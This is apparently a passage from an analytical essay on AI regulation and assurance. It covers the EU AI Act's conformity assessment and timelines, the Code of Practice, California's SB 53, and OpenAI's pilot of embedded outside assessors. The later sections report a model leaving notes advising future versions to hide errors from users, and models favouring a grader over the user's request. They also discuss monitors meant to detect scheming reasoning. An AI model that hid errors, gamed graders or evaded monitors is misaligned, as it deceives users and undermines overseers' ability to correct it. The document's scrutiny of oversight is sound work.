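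Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test such a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This resembles the shop's practice of fixing a failure limit and a number of attempts in advance, but the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the number of tests.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider alone assesses a system in seven of the eight high-risk areas, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation, confirms that the system's design process and monitoring match the documentation, and signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can demand the documents later, but no outsider has to see a test result before the system goes on sale.

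The eighth area is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the rule for this area. A provider that has applied the official technical standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A provider that hasn't applied those standards must use a notified body. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the documentation, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model only after other ways of checking have failed.

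For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, the provider follows the procedure in that product's law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. The European Commission can also extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas. When it does so, it must consider how well internal control works, according to *Article 43 conformity assessment*. According to the Commission's *Article 43* page, the 2026 Omnibus, a law that revised the AI Act, amended this article, but the page still shows the old text.

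For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the law relies on tests that the provider designs, runs and judges. A pipeline with signed records and limits set in advance would give an authority much more to examine afterwards than a folder of documents written shortly before the sale.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A conformity assessment lapses when the provider makes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change counts only if it also affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

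Suppose the shop sells its applicant-ranking tool to other companies. Correcting a typo in the menu is not a substantial modification. If the shop starts offering the tool for choosing whom to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the tool needs a new assessment. A supplier's unannounced model update is harder to classify. The shop did not plan it, so the answer depends on whether the update "affects" compliance. That could cover only updates that make the system break a requirement, or, more broadly, any update that could change the result of a required test. The broader reading is safer for applicants, but it would require a new assessment for nearly every new model.

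A company that reruns the release tests after an update and records the results has grounds for deciding whether the update is substantial. Under internal control, however, the same company makes the change, decides whether it is substantial, and carries out any new assessment.

The AI Act treats planned changes more leniently. According to The Art of Service, changes to a system that keeps learning after the sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way, except that the FDA has to authorise the plan, while a provider using internal control under the AI Act approves its own.

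Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. An employer that buys the ranking tool and retrains it on its own hiring decisions may therefore become responsible for assessing the retrained tool.

### Harmonised standards and the new dates

Harmonised standards should specify how to measure accuracy and robustness, which the AI Act leaves open. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them and then lists the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard. If they do, their system is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

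CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting the standards for the AI Act. Their drafts cover subjects including risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, which concerns a provider's quality management system. It covers how a company organises its work and sets no failure rate for a model, so a provider that followed it would still have to choose every threshold in its tests.

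The drafts came too late for the original deadline of August 2026, and this was the Commission's main reason for proposing a delay. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before that deadline. The dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2026 | Two new prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
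| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | End of the grace period for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this grace period. The exemption gives providers a reason to release before the deadline and to avoid large changes afterwards, including ones that would make the system safer.

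### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. These rules don't require a conformity assessment or a certificate. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the results.

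A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can do this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the law. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory commits to writing a framework that defines levels of risk and the conditions for accepting them. Before releasing a model, the signatory reports to the EU's AI Office on its evaluations and on why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified.

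The Code therefore combines a procedure with test results, and usually adds an outside evaluation, but it doesn't set a failure rate at which every developer has to stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, shows how much developers still decide for themselves. It sorts models into three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and for weapons. Whether a model has reached a tier is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The tiers for losing control of a model are mostly exploratory. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand.

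OpenAI has good reasons for some of this. It treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower limit, because users may later find better ways to use the model. A fixed score could therefore give false reassurance. But an outsider who reads the framework can't tell in advance which test result would stop a release.

### The American laws

The same OpenAI document also fulfills a requirement of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious incidents to the state. Under OpenAI's framework, a risk is severe if, for example, a single incident could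 cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires a published procedure and a summary of results, but it does not prescribe any test or require an outside audit. It works by making the company's own promises binding, which makes vague promises safer for a developer than specific ones. For example, a developer that promises to stop a release after two failures in 1,000 attempts can break the law by releasing after three, while it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to weigh all the evidence.

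In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. They describe a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies can verify the companies' claims. They think the law will produce evidence for later laws, but that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, the state could mostly check whether a company had published its documents, and would learn little about whether they were true.

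Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it centres on a published safety framework, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

Two other Californian bills dealt with outside assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm its model caused. The bill went further than SB 53 towards outside assessment, but organisations competing for developers' business might be lenient to win it. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct, but did not require most developers to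 hire an auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, comes closest to an audit requirement. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its new programme of outside assessments supports its commitments under the Accord.

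ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the harm, but unlike a voluntary assessor, a court can order a company to hand over internal messages.

### Standards for the tests themselves

If laws leave the choice of test to developers, technical standards could make the tests comparable. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. One part, from 2025, gives an overview of how established methods of software testing apply to AI systems. Work on other parts has covered verification and validation, red-teaming, and the quality of systems that answer text prompts. Standards like these can define terms and specify what a test report should contain, but they can't determine whether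 1 percent is an acceptable rate of disclosures for the shop, since that depends on what the agent does and whom a disclosure would hurt.

Australia's criteria for government agencies separate what agencies must do from what they should do. Under *Statement 28*, agencies must test an AI system's safety measures by giving it incorrect or harmful inputs and by injecting faults, which makes the seeded-fault method an official requirement. They must also test reliability over an extended period and under extreme conditions, but red-teaming is only recommended.

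The conformance criteria in *Statement 29* require agencies to verify compliance with policies and legislation, check the code against coding standards, and look for well-known vulnerabilities. *Statement 29* also warns that traditional code analysis tools have limits when applied to AI models. None of these criteria sets a sample size or a failure limit, so an agency can report that it has met the requirement whether it injects one fault or 500.

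Some organisations are working on tests whose content the developer never sees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark whose makers administer it privately and keep prompts in reserve to replace old ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a similar arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. Keeping the prompts secret prevents a developer from training on them, but it also makes it harder for the developer to find and dispute faulty test cases.

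AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits. They range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels help readers judge how much a particular audit could have found. An auditor who spends a week with documents the company selected should inspire less confidence than one with lasting access to the company's systems.

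### The assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors the model and responds to alarms, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine. Apollo therefore called for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would do such work, but OpenAI's account of the incident supports the argument about timing.

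In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for the evaluators' work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

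| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
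| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most precisely stated task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims that, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues to develop frontier models:

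- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to support by sampling. If the assessors read 10,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, by the rule of three. Over a million tasks, that would be about 300 attempts. The assessors can do better by searching all the records with software, but then they depend on the last claim, because a search of the model's reasoning can't find intentions the model didn't write down.

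Some evidence also counts against the claim about training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked.

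### How independent the assessors are

The terms protect the assessors' conclusions better than their evidence. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also describe the conditions it worked under and say how redactions affected its conclusions.

Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents assessors from publishing rumours as findings, but readers have to guess what OpenAI declined to confirm.

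Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. For six weeks, starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can read raw chains of thought. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

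In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly would probably stay silent.

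Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. Two other safety researchers whom OpenAI fired made similar criticisms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

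OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Access to training records and intermediate versions goes well beyond what outside testers usually get, and it is enough to test some important claims. But unlike an employee, an assessor can't follow an unexpected lead into another team's files without permission. Transluce also hopes for a longer assessment in 2027, which would again need OpenAI's agreement. Any assessor in that position has some reason to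 avoid a quarrel, even if it isn't paid.

The most important omission is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap thezvi points out. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, which OpenAI concedes is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire's work mainly helps OpenAI's researchers and resembles consulting more than assessment. An auditor of OpenAI's procedures would instead check, for instance, whether staff paused every run within the time the company's rules allow.

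Giving assessors deeper access would not ensure that readers can check their conclusions. METR investigated, with deep access, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. But thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR says the redactions include some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check an important part of its reasoning.

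Someone outside the company could still read the full evidence. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a board committee that is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to its parent foundation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers have to send their model reports to the AI Office. The office can ask for more and, since August 2026, can fine developers that break the AI Act. An assessor's unredacted findings would be more useful to a regulator with those powers than to the public, who can only read them.
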